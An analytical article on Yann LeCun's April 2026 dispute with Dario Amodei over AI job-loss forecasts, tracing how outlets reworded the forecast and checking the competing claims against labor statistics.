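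Users also questioned LeCun's choice of experts. One objected that nobody pays economists to be right, and another that Amodei probably had contacts across many industries. The second objection has some merit, since Amodei sells AI to businesses and may hear about their hiring plans before statisticians do. LeCun thought a technology executive knows roughly as much about labor economics as "the head of a Formula 1 racing team knows about thermodynamics". The head of a racing team depends on engines but employs other people to understand the physics.

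LeCun wrote that AI was "a good scapegoat" for the large layoffs companies had recently announced, and that uncertainty about international trade was probably a much bigger cause. He acknowledged that technological progress causes "temporary shifts in some jobs", but again denied that it causes long-term mass unemployment.

The last firmly dated post in the sequence is a reply to the user @rohanpaul_ai on 20 April. In it, LeCun (2026) wrote, "I love Geoff", and said that Hinton "understands even less than Dario" about technology and the labor market. He told people not to listen to AI scientists on such questions, "and even less to AI CEOs", and named the same five economists. The ranking is a little odd, because he thought Hinton, a scientist, understood less than Amodei, a chief executive, yet told people to listen to chief executives even less than to scientists. He may have meant that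 executives know more but have more to gain from exaggerating.

None of these posts gives a percentage, a deadline or an unemployment rate, or mentions tech jobs, entry-level jobs or any particular profession. LeCun refers to "the labor market", "some professions" and "some jobs", and the only outcome he explicitly rules out is long-term mass unemployment. The number and the class of jobs in the April reports therefore came from the clip, its caption or the journalists.

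In July 2026, 金融界 reported the quarrel as new and changed the order of LeCun's remarks. In its account, LeCun first reposts the interview with the argument about past technological revolutions, then, replying to a critic, tells people to listen to economists. He may have repeated himself that summer, but the report more likely retells the April exchange.

### What he knew in June 2025

LeCun had been attacking Amodei for almost a year, and not only about jobs. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports that a Threads user asked him whether Amodei was an "AI Doomer", an "AI Hyper" or both. LeCun replied that Amodei was a doomer who kept working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, anyway. He could think of only two explanations: Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or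 morally corrupt", or he had a "huge superiority complex" and believed that only he was enlightened enough to be trusted with AI.

That exchange doesn't mention employment, but the forecast came up within days. On 11 June 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spoke at VivaTech in Paris. According to Fortune (2025), someone asked him about Amodei's forecast, which the magazine worded as the automation of up to half of entry-level office jobs in five years. Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. He accused Amodei of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, so expensive that nobody else should, and "so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs". Huang was objecting to a much larger claim than the one in the question.

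The Decoder's *Nvidia's Huang disputes Anthropic CEO's claim* reports that LeCun echoed Huang's remarks and renewed his own criticism of Amodei. It doesn't specify which of the three complaints LeCun agreed with, so it doesn't prove that he had the job forecast in mind. But the forecast prompted Huang's remarks and appeared in headlines about them. LeCun had therefore probably seen both the version limited to entry-level office jobs and Huang's exaggeration of it ten months before he saw the clip.

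## How news outlets worded the forecast in April 2026

LeCun gave no number and named no kind of job in his posts, so journalists covering them had to find the forecast elsewhere. Some seem to have taken it from the clip or its caption, and others from articles almost a year old. As a result, people who read different reports that weekend could come away with different ideas of what Amodei had predicted.

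Three reports worded the forecast as one about tech jobs. Business Today opened with this version on 19 April, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East printed it as a quotation. Career Ahead, a careers website, described the prediction as "a 50% reduction in tech jobs" in its article *AI pioneer Yann LeCun rejects Anthropic’s 50 percent job loss prediction*.

The Times of India, Telecom Live and the Miami Herald kept the forecast limited to entry-level jobs. So did MIT's *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn’t convinced by Anthropic CEO’s warning* (2026), a short notice about comments the economist Daron Acemoglu made to Business Insider. Seven reports are too few to show which version most people read, and they are not a random sample.

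The table compares six of them with the Axios wording. Business Today has two rows because its article contains both versions.

| Outlet | Date | Jobs covered | Share | Certainty | Time span | Unemployment | Source named for the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | 28 May 2025 | Entry-level white-collar | Half | Could | One to five years | 10 to 20 percent | Its own interview |
| Business Today, opening | 19 April 2026 | All tech jobs | Up to half | Could | None | None | "Earlier remarks" |
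| Business Today, further down | 19 April 2026 | Entry-level white-collar | Nearly 50 percent | Could | One to five years | None | None |
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | April 2026 | All tech jobs, entry-level lawyers, consultants, finance professionals | 50 percent | Will | One to five years | None | Fox News |
| Career Ahead | Undated | Tech jobs | 50 percent | Could | None | None | None |
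| Telecom Live | Undated | Entry-level white-collar | "Several" jobs | Could | One to five years | None | "A recent TV interview" |
| Miami Herald | 20 April 2026 | Entry-level white-collar | Half | Could | Within five years | 10 to 20 percent | Axios |
| MIT | 22 April 2026 | Entry-level office jobs | 50 percent | Will | None | None | Business Insider |

### Two versions in one article

Business Today's headline mentions only an "AI job loss warning". In its first sentence, Business Today reports that LeCun criticized Amodei for warning that AI "could eliminate up to half of all tech jobs". A later subheading, "50% jobs at risk", doesn't specify the kind of job. The text below it is close to the Axios wording, with "nearly 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs" at risk over the same one to five years.

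The group at risk then changes twice more. Business Today quotes Amodei's January essay on AI that could do "most or all jobs" and ends with Jensen Huang's complaint that Amodei thinks "everyone will lose their jobs". In all, the article mentions five groups: all tech jobs, jobs in general, entry-level white-collar jobs, most or all jobs, and everyone.

Business Today presents the accurate wording, about nearly half of junior office jobs, as a separate claim by Amodei, so it doesn't correct the opening sentence's claim about half of all tech jobs. Because the two claims are compatible, a careful reader with no other source would probably conclude that Amodei had forecast both and that LeCun had rejected the one about tech jobs, since the opening sentence connects only that one with his criticism.

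Business Today also cut words that might have shown readers that Amodei's forecast of job losses was about entry-level jobs. It quotes him as expecting AI that is "enough to do most or all jobs… in much less than 5 years". The ellipsis replaces "not just entry level". His forecast of losses comes earlier in the same sentence of the essay, before the quotation starts. Without it, the quotation looks like an even bolder prediction of job losses, when Amodei was estimating what AI would be able to do.

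Other material in the article, such as the word "sugar-coating", comes from the Axios column, which Business Today does not name. In the same passage, where Axios wrote "the possible mass elimination of jobs", Business Today wrote "mass layoffs". Layoffs were only the last stage of the job losses that VandeHei and Allen described. Business Today also left out the column's phrase "especially entry-level gigs".

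Someone on the Business Today desk most likely took the opening from the clip or its caption and the background from older coverage, and didn't notice that the two conflicted. The article was online by early Sunday afternoon in India, within a day of LeCun's post, so there can't have been much time for checking.

### How "entry-level" dropped out

Axios described the jobs by category. The Times of India named professions instead, but still limited the forecast to entry-level jobs. It wrote "entry-level tech, law, consulting and finance jobs", where "entry-level" applies to all four fields because it comes before the whole list and "jobs" comes after it.

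The clip sentence, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East printed as Amodei's words, lists the same fields in a different construction. It begins with "50% of all tech jobs" and goes on to "entry-level lawyers, consultants, and finance professionals". In English, an adjective can apply to later items in a list but not to earlier ones. In "chairs, used tables and lamps", for example, "used" can describe the lamps but not the chairs. "Entry-level" can therefore limit the lawyers, consultants and finance professionals but not the tech jobs, and the word "all" confirms that the tech jobs include every level.

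MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East shortened the list within a single article. The quotation covers tech, lawyers, consultants and finance professionals, but the opening sentence mentions only Amodei's remarks on AI "reducing 50% of tech jobs". Because "entry-level" came after tech in the quotation, shortening the list also removed the limit to beginners. The same cut to the Times of India's list would have left "entry-level tech jobs", which is too narrow but still about beginners.

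A writer could also have got the tech-jobs version from the Axios phrase "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs", without the clip. Replacing "entry-level white-collar" with "tech" gives "half of all tech jobs", the exact words Business Today printed after "up to". Someone summarizing the forecast from memory might easily make that swap, especially since Amodei runs a technology company. But the clip better explains Business Today's wording, because the article is about LeCun's reply to the clip.

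Career Ahead may have copied the error from Business Today, or both outlets may have followed another article. Both move from the job forecast to Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic had withheld over security concerns, and then to Huang, and both use the same quotation from LeCun about Mythos. Career Ahead is therefore probably not independent evidence that journalists misread the clip.

Career Ahead's version also differs in using the word "reduction". Read literally, a 50 percent reduction is a net figure, so if AI creates some technical jobs, reaching it would require more job losses than "eliminate half" would. For example, a software company that dismisses 100 programmers and hires 100 people to supervise the AI that replaced them has eliminated 100 tech jobs without reducing its total number of tech jobs. The writer probably didn't intend this distinction, but anyone testing the forecast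 against employment figures would have to decide whether it refers to jobs eliminated or to the net change.

Whether a report kept "could" did not depend on which jobs it named. Business Today changed the jobs in its opening and kept "could". MIT kept the jobs but described a warning that half of them "will be eliminated". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East made both changes, and the Miami Herald made neither in its main statement of the forecast. Some writers probably copied a caption while others used "will" out of habit, as people often do after "warning that". If all the errors had come from one faulty text, the two changes would tend to appear together.

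News outlets were still rewording the forecast in May. In the *Fortune* article *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, Angelo (2026) still limited the forecast to entry-level white-collar jobs but wrote that AI "will" wipe out half of them.

Turning a caption into a quotation is more serious than changing a verb. Readers expect a paraphrase to be a little loose, and a journalist who doubts one can look for the original words, but quotation marks suggest that someone has already found them. After MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East printed the clip sentence as something Amodei told Fox News, another writer could repeat it in good faith, including the phrase "completely wiped out".

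In July, 金融界 also put the forecast in quotation marks, but in a milder form. It quotes Amodei as saying that a considerable part of white-collar work "may" go to AI, possibly even 50 percent. The less careful headline has him saying that AI may replace 50 percent of white-collar posts in one to five years, without the word "junior" or any hint that 50 percent is the upper limit. Someone who saw only the headline would think that half of all office workers, from trainees to partners, might lose their jobs.

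Telecom Live left out the number. Its text, which ends with a "Read more" link and looks like the start of another outlet's story, describes AI eliminating "several entry-level white-collar jobs" across tech, law, consulting, finance and other sectors. The writer must have meant several kinds of job, since "several" jobs would literally be a handful, but even that reading doesn't convey the forecast's scale. Telecom Live does identify the right workers, unlike Business Today's opening, which gives roughly the right share but applies it to the wrong workers.

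### Old interviews and missing figures

Telecom Live and the Times of India both wrote that Amodei had given his warning in a "recent" television interview. The forecast was almost eleven months old by then, and calling the interview recent makes it seem that Amodei had issued a new warning that spring.

Presenting the forecast as new also moves its deadline almost a year later. When LeCun posted on 18 April, the earliest date in the forecast, counted from the Axios column, was less than six weeks away. Readers who knew this could already have asked whether junior office jobs were disappearing on anything like the predicted scale, but anyone who thought the forecast was new would have seen no reason to ask for another year.

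Business Today handled the date better, referring to Amodei's "earlier remarks" and reporting the user's correction. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also reported the correction, but only after an opening in which LeCun seems to be responding to a new statement by Amodei.

The Miami Herald article, which comes from the financial site TheStreet and doesn't mention LeCun, repeats the Axios forecast almost exactly but doesn't say that Axios published it in May 2025. It also gives no date for the Fox interview. The only one of Amodei's appearances it dates is Davos, in January 2026. The headline refers to a "shocking admission", so most readers would assume that the undated interviews took place after Davos.

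The article's summary of key figures also mixes the two interviews. It credits Axios with the share of jobs, which it gives as "up to 50%", although the article's second paragraph says "half". It credits Fox News with the period of one to five years, but on Fox, Amodei gave that period only for the start of big effects. The combined forecast still matches the one in Axios, which had printed the same share with the same range of years.

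The two outlets also disagree about where Amodei called AI a general labor substitute for humans. Business Today attributes the phrase to his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The Miami Herald writes that he "said" it, right after a sentence about Davos. He may have used the phrase in both places, but the essay is the safer attribution.

Among the April reports in the table, only the Miami Herald includes the forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment. The clip sentence has no unemployment figure, so writers who relied on it would not have seen one there. Business Today had less excuse, because it borrowed from the Axios column, which includes the figure. The omission matters more in articles about LeCun, because he was writing about long-term mass unemployment and no other part of the forecast measures unemployment. Without the figure, Business Today gives readers nothing to connect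 the claim about tech jobs with LeCun's answer about the labor market.

Few of the reports would have helped readers check the wording. Among the April reports in the table, only the Miami Herald's credits Axios. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East names Fox News, but the Fox remarks that ANI later published are about entry-level jobs and don't include the 50 percent figure.

Blockchain.News and Career Ahead both call LeCun Meta's chief AI scientist, a job he had left. The X profile shown with his 20 April post reads "Ex-Chief AI Scientist at Meta". Blockchain.News reproduces what looks like an older version of that profile, which would explain its error. Readers who believed the old title would think that Meta, one of Anthropic's largest competitors, was attacking Anthropic through a senior employee, and would not learn that LeCun had his own startup.

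Blockchain.News also says LeCun insisted on "peer-reviewed evidence", a phrase absent from his quoted posts, and omits that he told people not to listen to him either. Career Ahead says he wants people to focus on how AI can augment human abilities. He may well hold this common view, but it isn't in the posts from those days that other outlets quoted. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East softened "Don't listen" into advice not to be alarmed by Altman, Bengio, Hinton or LeCun himself. That wording doesn't fit LeCun, who was trying to calm people down.

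### Whether "tech jobs" is fair shorthand

The best defense of these reports is that "tech jobs" is a convenient label and that anyone who reads on will find the full forecast. On this view, the news was that a famous AI scientist had called another AI leader ignorant, and the exact class of jobs was background, which journalists have to simplify.

Business Today and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East both mentioned tech jobs in the opening sentences of their articles. Neither headline mentions them, though the latter refers to an "AI Job Apocalypse Prediction". Limited headline space therefore doesn't explain why the outlets wrote "tech" instead of "entry-level white-collar", since the opening sentences had room for the longer phrase.

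Business Insider's headline, as MIT reproduces it, uses a better abbreviation, "white-collar jobs wipeout". It omits "entry-level" and the share of jobs, so it also makes the forecast look broader than it was. But a trainee accountant who reads it will know that the forecast concerns her. If she reads about half of all tech jobs instead, she may decide that it doesn't, because that wording changes which workers the forecast covers.

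Of the three outlets that described the forecast as being about tech jobs, only Business Today gave readers a way to notice the error. It includes the correct version later in its article, but doesn't identify it as the same forecast. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East says only that Amodei "has been sharing his views" on the subject for a while, and Career Ahead doesn't give the correct version either. The Times of India also recounts the older forecast later in its article, but it had the least need of a correction because it had kept the limit to entry-level jobs from the start.

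Business Today probably exaggerated the forecast through carelessness and haste, not on purpose. A writer who wanted to frighten people would hardly have kept "could" and "up to", or printed the more accurate wording a few paragraphs later.

The tech-jobs version did not become the standard one. When *Fortune* and the telecoms magazine Capacity covered LeCun's interview with Axios in early May, both described the forecast as limited to entry-level jobs, perhaps because they were working from that interview and not from the clip. But Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) introduced a new error when it referred to Amodei's "20 per cent job-loss prediction". Twenty percent was the top of his range for unemployment. Readers who remembered the 50 percent figure could easily have thought that he had cut his forecast by more than half.

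## Which version LeCun was answering

When LeCun wrote that Amodei was wrong, he was most likely looking at a caption about the loss of half of some group of jobs. But the argument he then gave contradicts a different part of the forecast, the 10 to 20 percent unemployment, and only if that unemployment lasts for years.

The original caption hasn't surfaced, and it is still unclear whether it limited the tech jobs to "entry-level" ones. Kashmir Reader's *Nobel economist challenges Anthropic CEO's 'white-collar bloodbath' prediction* (2026), an agency report, describes Amodei as predicting the loss of "up to 50% of all entry-level tech, law, consulting and finance jobs". This wording includes "all", as the clip sentence does, but covers only junior workers. It is slight evidence that the caption was about junior workers too, but it is so close to The Times of India's wording that one may derive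 from the other. LeCun had probably also seen the entry-level version in June 2025. His posts don't quote any version, so his reasoning is the better guide to what he was rejecting.

### The argument from history

LeCun spread his reasoning over several replies, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes. Put together, they make this argument:

1. Earlier technologies made people more productive and displaced or eliminated some professions.
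2. None of them caused long-term mass unemployment.
3. AI is another technological revolution and does not differ in kind from the earlier ones.
4. So AI will not cause long-term mass unemployment.

LeCun words his claim about unemployment in two ways. In one reply he writes that technological progress "has never caused" it, which describes the past and could stop being true. In another he writes that progress "never causes" it, which is a general law. If that law holds, AI won't cause unemployment either, but Amodei would deny that it holds. LeCun gives no mechanism in these posts. Economists usually say that cheaper production leaves customers with money to spend on other things, and that employers then hire people to supply those things. This argument holds as long as people are needed to supply them.

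The historical argument generalizes from a few cases, such as steam, electricity and computers, in which machines took over some kinds of work and left plenty that only people could do. These cases are decent evidence about a new technology if it resembles the old ones, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that AI is not fundamentally different.

Atkinson (2025), of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, had already made this argument against Amodei in the *Wall Street Journal*, about a week after the Axios column. He wrote that people had adapted to earlier technological disruptions. He also recalled a 2013 paper in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at risk. The foundation's summary shows that he was answering the forecast of the loss of half of entry-level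 white-collar jobs within five years and unemployment as high as 20 percent. The Oxford estimate supports his argument less than it seems to, because a job can be at risk for decades without disappearing.

### What the argument contradicts

LeCun's argument is compatible with the loss of half of all tech jobs, because he grants that technology has eliminated whole professions. If AI halved the number of programmers by 2030 and those who lost their jobs became teachers, electricians or something nobody has thought of yet, the tech-jobs version would have come true, and so would everything LeCun wrote about unemployment. He did write that professions were "progressively" displaced, which fits poorly with a profession losing half its jobs in five years, but he didn't base any argument on the word.

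The loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs fits LeCun's account of history less well. Many professions start with entry-level office work, so a trainee who can't get into law may be unable to get into accounting either. His phrase "temporary shifts in some jobs" sounds too mild for that. Even so, the loss would contradict his conclusion only if large numbers of the people who would have held those jobs stayed out of work for years.

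Unemployment of 10 to 20 percent would be mass unemployment by any ordinary standard, so the two men do disagree here if the forecast means lasting unemployment. VandeHei and Allen wrote "spike", which suggests that the rate would come down again. American unemployment reached nearly 15 percent in April 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses, and was below 7 percent by December. If AI caused a spike like that in 2028, Amodei's unemployment forecast would be right without contradicting LeCun's generalization.

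LeCun does not say how many years count as long-term. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines the "long-term unemployed" as people who have been jobless for 27 weeks or more. There were 1.8 million of them in March 2026, about 1 percent of the labor force. This definition doesn't settle what LeCun meant, because it applies to individuals and he was writing about whole economies. An economy could have long-term mass unemployment, such as a 15 percent rate for a decade, without anyone counting as long-term unemployed if each person found work within five months.

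Amodei has sometimes described the trouble as temporary. On CNN he spoke of "an adjustment period", which might be LeCun's temporary shifts described by someone more worried about them. The two clearly disagree only where Amodei argues that people won't be able to adjust.

### Faster and broader than before

Amodei answers the argument from history by saying that AI is arriving faster than earlier technologies and affects more kinds of work at once. Briefly's *Stop calling it inevitable* quotes his concern that "the normal adaptive mechanisms will be overwhelmed", but it also inflates his forecast to "more than half" of entry-level white-collar jobs.

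LeCun's argument could fail because of AI's speed alone, even if AI is no different in kind from earlier technologies. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an economy can move two million displaced office workers a year into new jobs. If AI displaces one and a half million a year, they all find work. If it displaces four million a year, the number still looking for work grows by two million annually and reaches ten million after five years. Even if displacement then stopped, the economy would need another five years to absorb them. High unemployment could therefore last a decade simply because AI displaced people faster than they could change jobs.

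Amodei argues in his January essay that AI's breadth leaves displaced workers fewer fields to move to. The historical pattern depended on such moves, so it may not hold for AI.

LeCun addressed both points in his interview with Axios, published on 4 May. On speed, he said that new technologies have historically taken 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, that gives 2037, long after Amodei's five years run out. Counting from 2012, when deep learning began to win image-recognition contests, it gives 2027. Whether the rule helps him therefore depends on the starting point. A lag also only delays the effect, so it is a good reply to "within one to five years" but does not support "never".

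On breadth, LeCun said AI tools are powerful but "still not very good at reasoning", and that the current approach won't reach human-level AI "for quite a while". If he is right, there will be plenty of work left for people. But his assessment is based on the models of May 2026, so it can go out of date much faster than a claim about two centuries of economic history.

Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* presents the wider dispute as one between people who build AI, who expect it to eliminate many millions of jobs, and people who study labor markets, who don't. It concludes that at least one group is "badly wrong", but both could be right if the builders are counting every job that disappears and the economists are subtracting new jobs from that total.

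Not all economists find the historical record as reassuring as LeCun does. On 6 April, twelve days before LeCun's first post, The Star's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) described how economists had often attributed predictions of widespread job losses to a failure to learn from past technological revolutions. The headline indicates that this attitude was changing.

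### How many jobs it would take

Official figures show how far apart the three claims are. In March 2026, the last month with data before LeCun's posts, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 170.1 million people in the American labor force, of whom 7.24 million were unemployed. That is 4.3 percent. If AI eliminates L million jobs, and everyone who loses one keeps looking and nobody finds another, the new rate is

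(7.24 + L) / 170.1

Each million lost jobs therefore adds about 0.6 of a percentage point to the unemployment rate. It would take 9.8 million more unemployed people to reach 10 percent, or 26.8 million more to reach 20 percent.

The number of tech jobs depends on what counts as one. A narrow count covers people who do technical work, whoever employs them. The nearest official category is "computer and mathematical occupations", which made up 3.4 percent of employment in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025*. That is about 5.3 million of the 155.5 million jobs given for that month in the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Both figures come from an employer survey that excludes the self-employed. The Bureau's count from the household survey, which includes them, was 6.4 million people in 2024. CompTIA, which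 sells training and certificates for IT workers, put the number in tech occupations at 5.9 million in May 2026, according to Georgia CEO's *Tech Hiring Lifts National Job Growth, Demonstrates Rising Demand for Tech Talent* (2026).

A broad count adds people in sales, finance, personnel and other business roles at technology companies. CompTIA's *State of the Tech Workforce 2026* (2026) uses this definition, and CompTIA's *Key employment metrics, market insights and the impact of AI* (2026) forecasts a total of nearly 9.8 million for 2026. A count of jobs at technology companies alone would be smaller, because 60 percent of technical workers work in other industries.

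| Jobs eliminated | Source of the count | Millions lost | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (March 2026) | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 0 | 4.3% |
| Half of computer and mathematical jobs, employer survey | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2.6 | 5.8% |
| Half of tech occupations | Georgia CEO | 3.0 | 6.0% |
| Half of computer and mathematical jobs, household survey | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 3.2 | 6.1% |
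| Half of tech jobs, broad count | CompTIA | 4.9 | 7.1% |
| Every tech job, broad count | CompTIA | 9.8 | 10.0% |

Even on the broad count, losing half of all tech jobs would leave unemployment well short of 10 percent. For unemployment to reach 10 percent, AI would have to eliminate every tech job in the country, including non-technical jobs at software companies, such as payroll clerk. A rate of 6 or 7 percent would mean a bad recession, but few people would call it mass unemployment. If the caption was about half of all tech jobs, LeCun's remarks on mass unemployment were a reply to a much bigger claim than the one he had read.

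Adding the other occupations in the clip sentence doesn't make up the difference. In the 2024 household figures, 1.8 million people worked in legal occupations and 9.9 million in business and financial ones, a group that includes most consultants. If AI eliminated half of those jobs at every level of seniority, and half of computer and mathematical jobs, the unemployment rate would be about 9.6 percent. The sentence covers only entry-level lawyers, and probably only entry-level consultants and finance workers, so it implies far fewer lost jobs.

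Nobody counts entry-level white-collar jobs, so the calculation has to start from the unemployment figure and work out how many such jobs there would need to be. If losing half of them is to put 9.8 million people out of work, there would need to be about 19.5 million. Reaching 20 percent unemployment would require about 53.6 million such jobs.

The lower figure, 10 percent unemployment, is believable. In March 2026, 72.0 million Americans worked in management, professional and related occupations and 30.5 million in sales and office occupations. If all 102.5 million were white-collar workers, about a fifth of them would have to be in entry-level jobs to produce 10 percent unemployment, and slightly more than half to produce 20 percent. But these groups include nurses, schoolteachers and supermarket cashiers. Excluding health practitioners, educators and sales staff from the 2024 figures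 leaves about 66 million people, though it also leaves out some office workers, such as insurance agents. Entry-level jobs would then have to make up 29 percent of the total to produce 10 percent unemployment, and 81 percent to produce 20 percent.

Another rough check is to define entry-level workers by age. About 14.6 million people aged 20 to 24 had jobs in March 2026. If 63 percent of them were in the broad white-collar groups, the same share as in the whole workforce, losing half of those white-collar jobs would raise unemployment to 7 percent. Counting everyone under 35 as entry-level would raise it to nearly 14 percent. The real numbers are probably lower, since young people are more likely than older workers to work in restaurants, and many people in their early thirties are no longer in entry-level jobs.

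The two halves of the Axios forecast are therefore consistent at 10 percent unemployment but not at 20. For unemployment to reach 20 percent, the losses would have to spread to senior staff, or unemployed office workers would have to cut their spending so much that shops and restaurants also laid people off.

All these rates hold only if no displaced worker finds another job. LeCun disputes that, arguing in effect that nearly all of them are rehired, given time. If half were rehired, 20 percent unemployment would require 107 million entry-level white-collar jobs, more than all the jobs in the broad white-collar groups.

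These rates also hold only if nobody gives up looking for work. In November 2026 the American economy lost 6,000 jobs, but unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because about 178,000 people left the labor force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). If AI eliminated 9.8 million jobs and a third of the people affected stopped looking, the rate would be 8.2 percent instead of 10. LeCun could then claim that there was no mass unemployment even though millions of people who wanted work had stopped looking for it.

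### "Ridiculously stupid"

In May LeCun responded to a specific number for the first time. According to Axios, he called the idea that AI will erase 20 percent of jobs "ridiculously stupid" and said that some roles would disappear and new ones would emerge. Axios quotes only those two words directly, so it isn't clear whether he or the interviewer brought up the 20 percent.

The figure does not exactly match any version of Amodei's forecast. The closest is his remark to VandeHei and Allen that "20% of people don't have jobs", or the top of their unemployment range. Losing 20 percent of jobs would be worse than 20 percent unemployment. In March 2026, 162.8 million people were employed. If a fifth of them, 32.6 million, joined those already unemployed, the unemployment rate would be 23.4 percent. Losing only about 16 percent of jobs would bring the rate to 20 percent. Someone at Axios, or LeCun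 himself, probably confused the share of jobs lost with the unemployment rate, as Capacity did two days later.

The unemployment figure covers the whole economy, whoever supplied it. Axios's account of the interview does not mention tech jobs or the loss of half of any type of job, and it links LeCun's confidence about jobs to "mass unemployment". This fits his April argument well, but it is weak evidence of what he had read in April, because the interview took place more than two weeks later and a question may have steered him towards the unemployment figure.

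LeCun's advice to students suggests that he also doubts the entry-level forecast. He told Axios that young people should still go to college, because AI will increase demand for educated, critical thinkers, and recommended subjects "with a long shelf life", such as physics and electrical engineering. Angelo adds that LeCun did not want fear of a shortage of entry-level jobs to deter them. A student who started a four-year degree in the autumn of 2026 would graduate in 2030, when Amodei's five years end. LeCun would probably have hesitated to give this advice if he expected half of junior office jobs to be gone by then. His advice doesn't strictly contradict the forecast, though, because a degree could still pay off over a forty-year career that began badly.

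LeCun also predicted that "everyone is going to be a boss", managing AI agents instead of people. A junior analyst could keep her job by managing agents, though nearly everything she does would change, or her manager could use agents to replace her. LeCun's prediction allows for both. Axios mentions, as a reason for optimism, that AI may help entry-level workers improve more than top performers. That could make juniors better value for employers, but it could also mean that a company needs fewer of them.

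### Daron Acemoglu's answer

LeCun told people to listen to economists and named five. One of them, Daron Acemoglu, soon responded to the forecast in an interview that Business Insider published on 22 April. According to MIT's summary, he was asked about a warning that 50 percent of entry-level office jobs will be eliminated. So he was answering something close to the Axios wording, not the tech-jobs version.

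According to Kashmir Reader, Acemoglu thought Amodei might be overlooking how "messy" many white-collar jobs are. He said coding, translation and customer service are vulnerable to automation, but even these involve interpretation, empathy and problem-solving that AI can't easily replicate. He also accused technologists of "motivated reasoning", saying they believe in their models partly because the belief helps them compete and raise money. He said displacement depends on how organizations adopt the technology, whether new jobs appear and how wages respond.

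This objects to the "half" more directly than anything LeCun wrote. If a junior lawyer's day includes calming a client and noticing that two documents don't agree, software that drafts contracts has not replaced her. Acemoglu had also disputed the timing on 18 April, the day of LeCun's first post, when he said in Toronto that widespread automation would not come in the next few years, contrary to Amodei's and Altman's predictions (Hemmadi, 2026). He called the delay good news for anyone who wanted to regulate AI companies.

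Unlike LeCun, however, he does not say "never". He considers a 20% job loss unlikely if AI develops as he expects, but Kashmir Reader quotes his warning that "if we lose 20% of jobs in the United States, democracy won't survive", and reports that he urged governments and businesses to plan for several outcomes. Less than two weeks after the interview, LeCun called the idea of losing that share of jobs ridiculously stupid.

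In June Acemoglu gave Fortune (2026) an example closer to the entry-level forecast, asking what it would do to democracy if 30 or 40 percent of new university graduates couldn't find jobs. American universities award about two million bachelor's degrees a year, so if 40 percent of one year's graduates were looking for work and finding none, the unemployment rate would rise by only about half a percentage point. Someone watching only for mass unemployment, as LeCun does, could miss this problem at first.

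Acemoglu's doubts also rest partly on a judgment about AI. He told Fortune that current models can't read a room or connect ideas from different fields when the link isn't obvious, and he was skeptical that AGI is close. LeCun agrees with him on these points and Amodei doesn't, but both know more about what AI can do than Acemoglu, who is an economist.

### Whether he was disputing a figure at all

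LeCun may have been objecting to Amodei making any forecast about jobs, whether the figure was 5 percent or 50, rather than to a particular version of this one. His first post is mostly about what Amodei knows, and he included himself among the people nobody should listen to. Business Today summarized him as adding that even AI leaders are not qualified to predict employment.

This explains why LeCun never quoted the number and didn't care that the clip was old. He objected that Amodei isn't an economist, and correcting the date or the kind of jobs wouldn't change that.

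It doesn't explain everything, though. "Dario is wrong" is a claim about the forecast as well as the forecaster, since ignorant people sometimes guess correctly. When another user argued that AI was different, LeCun sent him to the economists but also gave his own argument, about two centuries of technology and unemployment. In May he called a particular prediction stupid. This is somewhat at odds with "don't listen to me". He could say that he was only passing on what economists think, but Acemoglu, at least, is more worried than LeCun's argument suggests.

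LeCun's remark that Hinton understood even less than Amodei suggests he had in mind a forecast the two men share. Transformer names Hinton among those warning of "impending mass unemployment", as Amodei has. The forecast about half of entry-level white-collar jobs is Amodei's own.

LeCun most likely saw a dramatic number from Amodei, whom he already distrusted, took it as another prediction that AI would cause mass unemployment, and attacked both the prediction and Amodei's right to make it. He didn't need to check whether the caption referred to tech jobs or entry-level jobs, because his posts would have read the same either way.

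## The evidence and Amodei's own revisions after April 2026

LeCun told people to ask economists, who had some evidence by December 2026. Each version of the forecast needs different data. The official unemployment rate tests the prediction of 10 to 20 percent unemployment, while the prediction about half of entry-level office jobs requires figures on junior office workers, and the tech-jobs version requires figures on programmers or technology companies. So far, unemployment is slightly lower than when Axios published the forecast, young people in office work are finding fewer openings, and nothing suggests that tech jobs are halving.

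### Unemployment

The American unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in May 2025. It reached 4.6 percent that November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and was down to 4.0 percent a year later.

Part of that fall came from a shrinking labor force, which lost a million people over the year, as Rainey reports. If all of them had stayed and been out of work, the rate would be about 4.6 percent, the same as a year earlier. That assumption is extreme, since some of them must have retired, and even so the rate would be far below 10 percent. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and the government lowered its figures for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics still called the report "awesomely strong", because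 he thinks nearly everyone who wants a job already has one.

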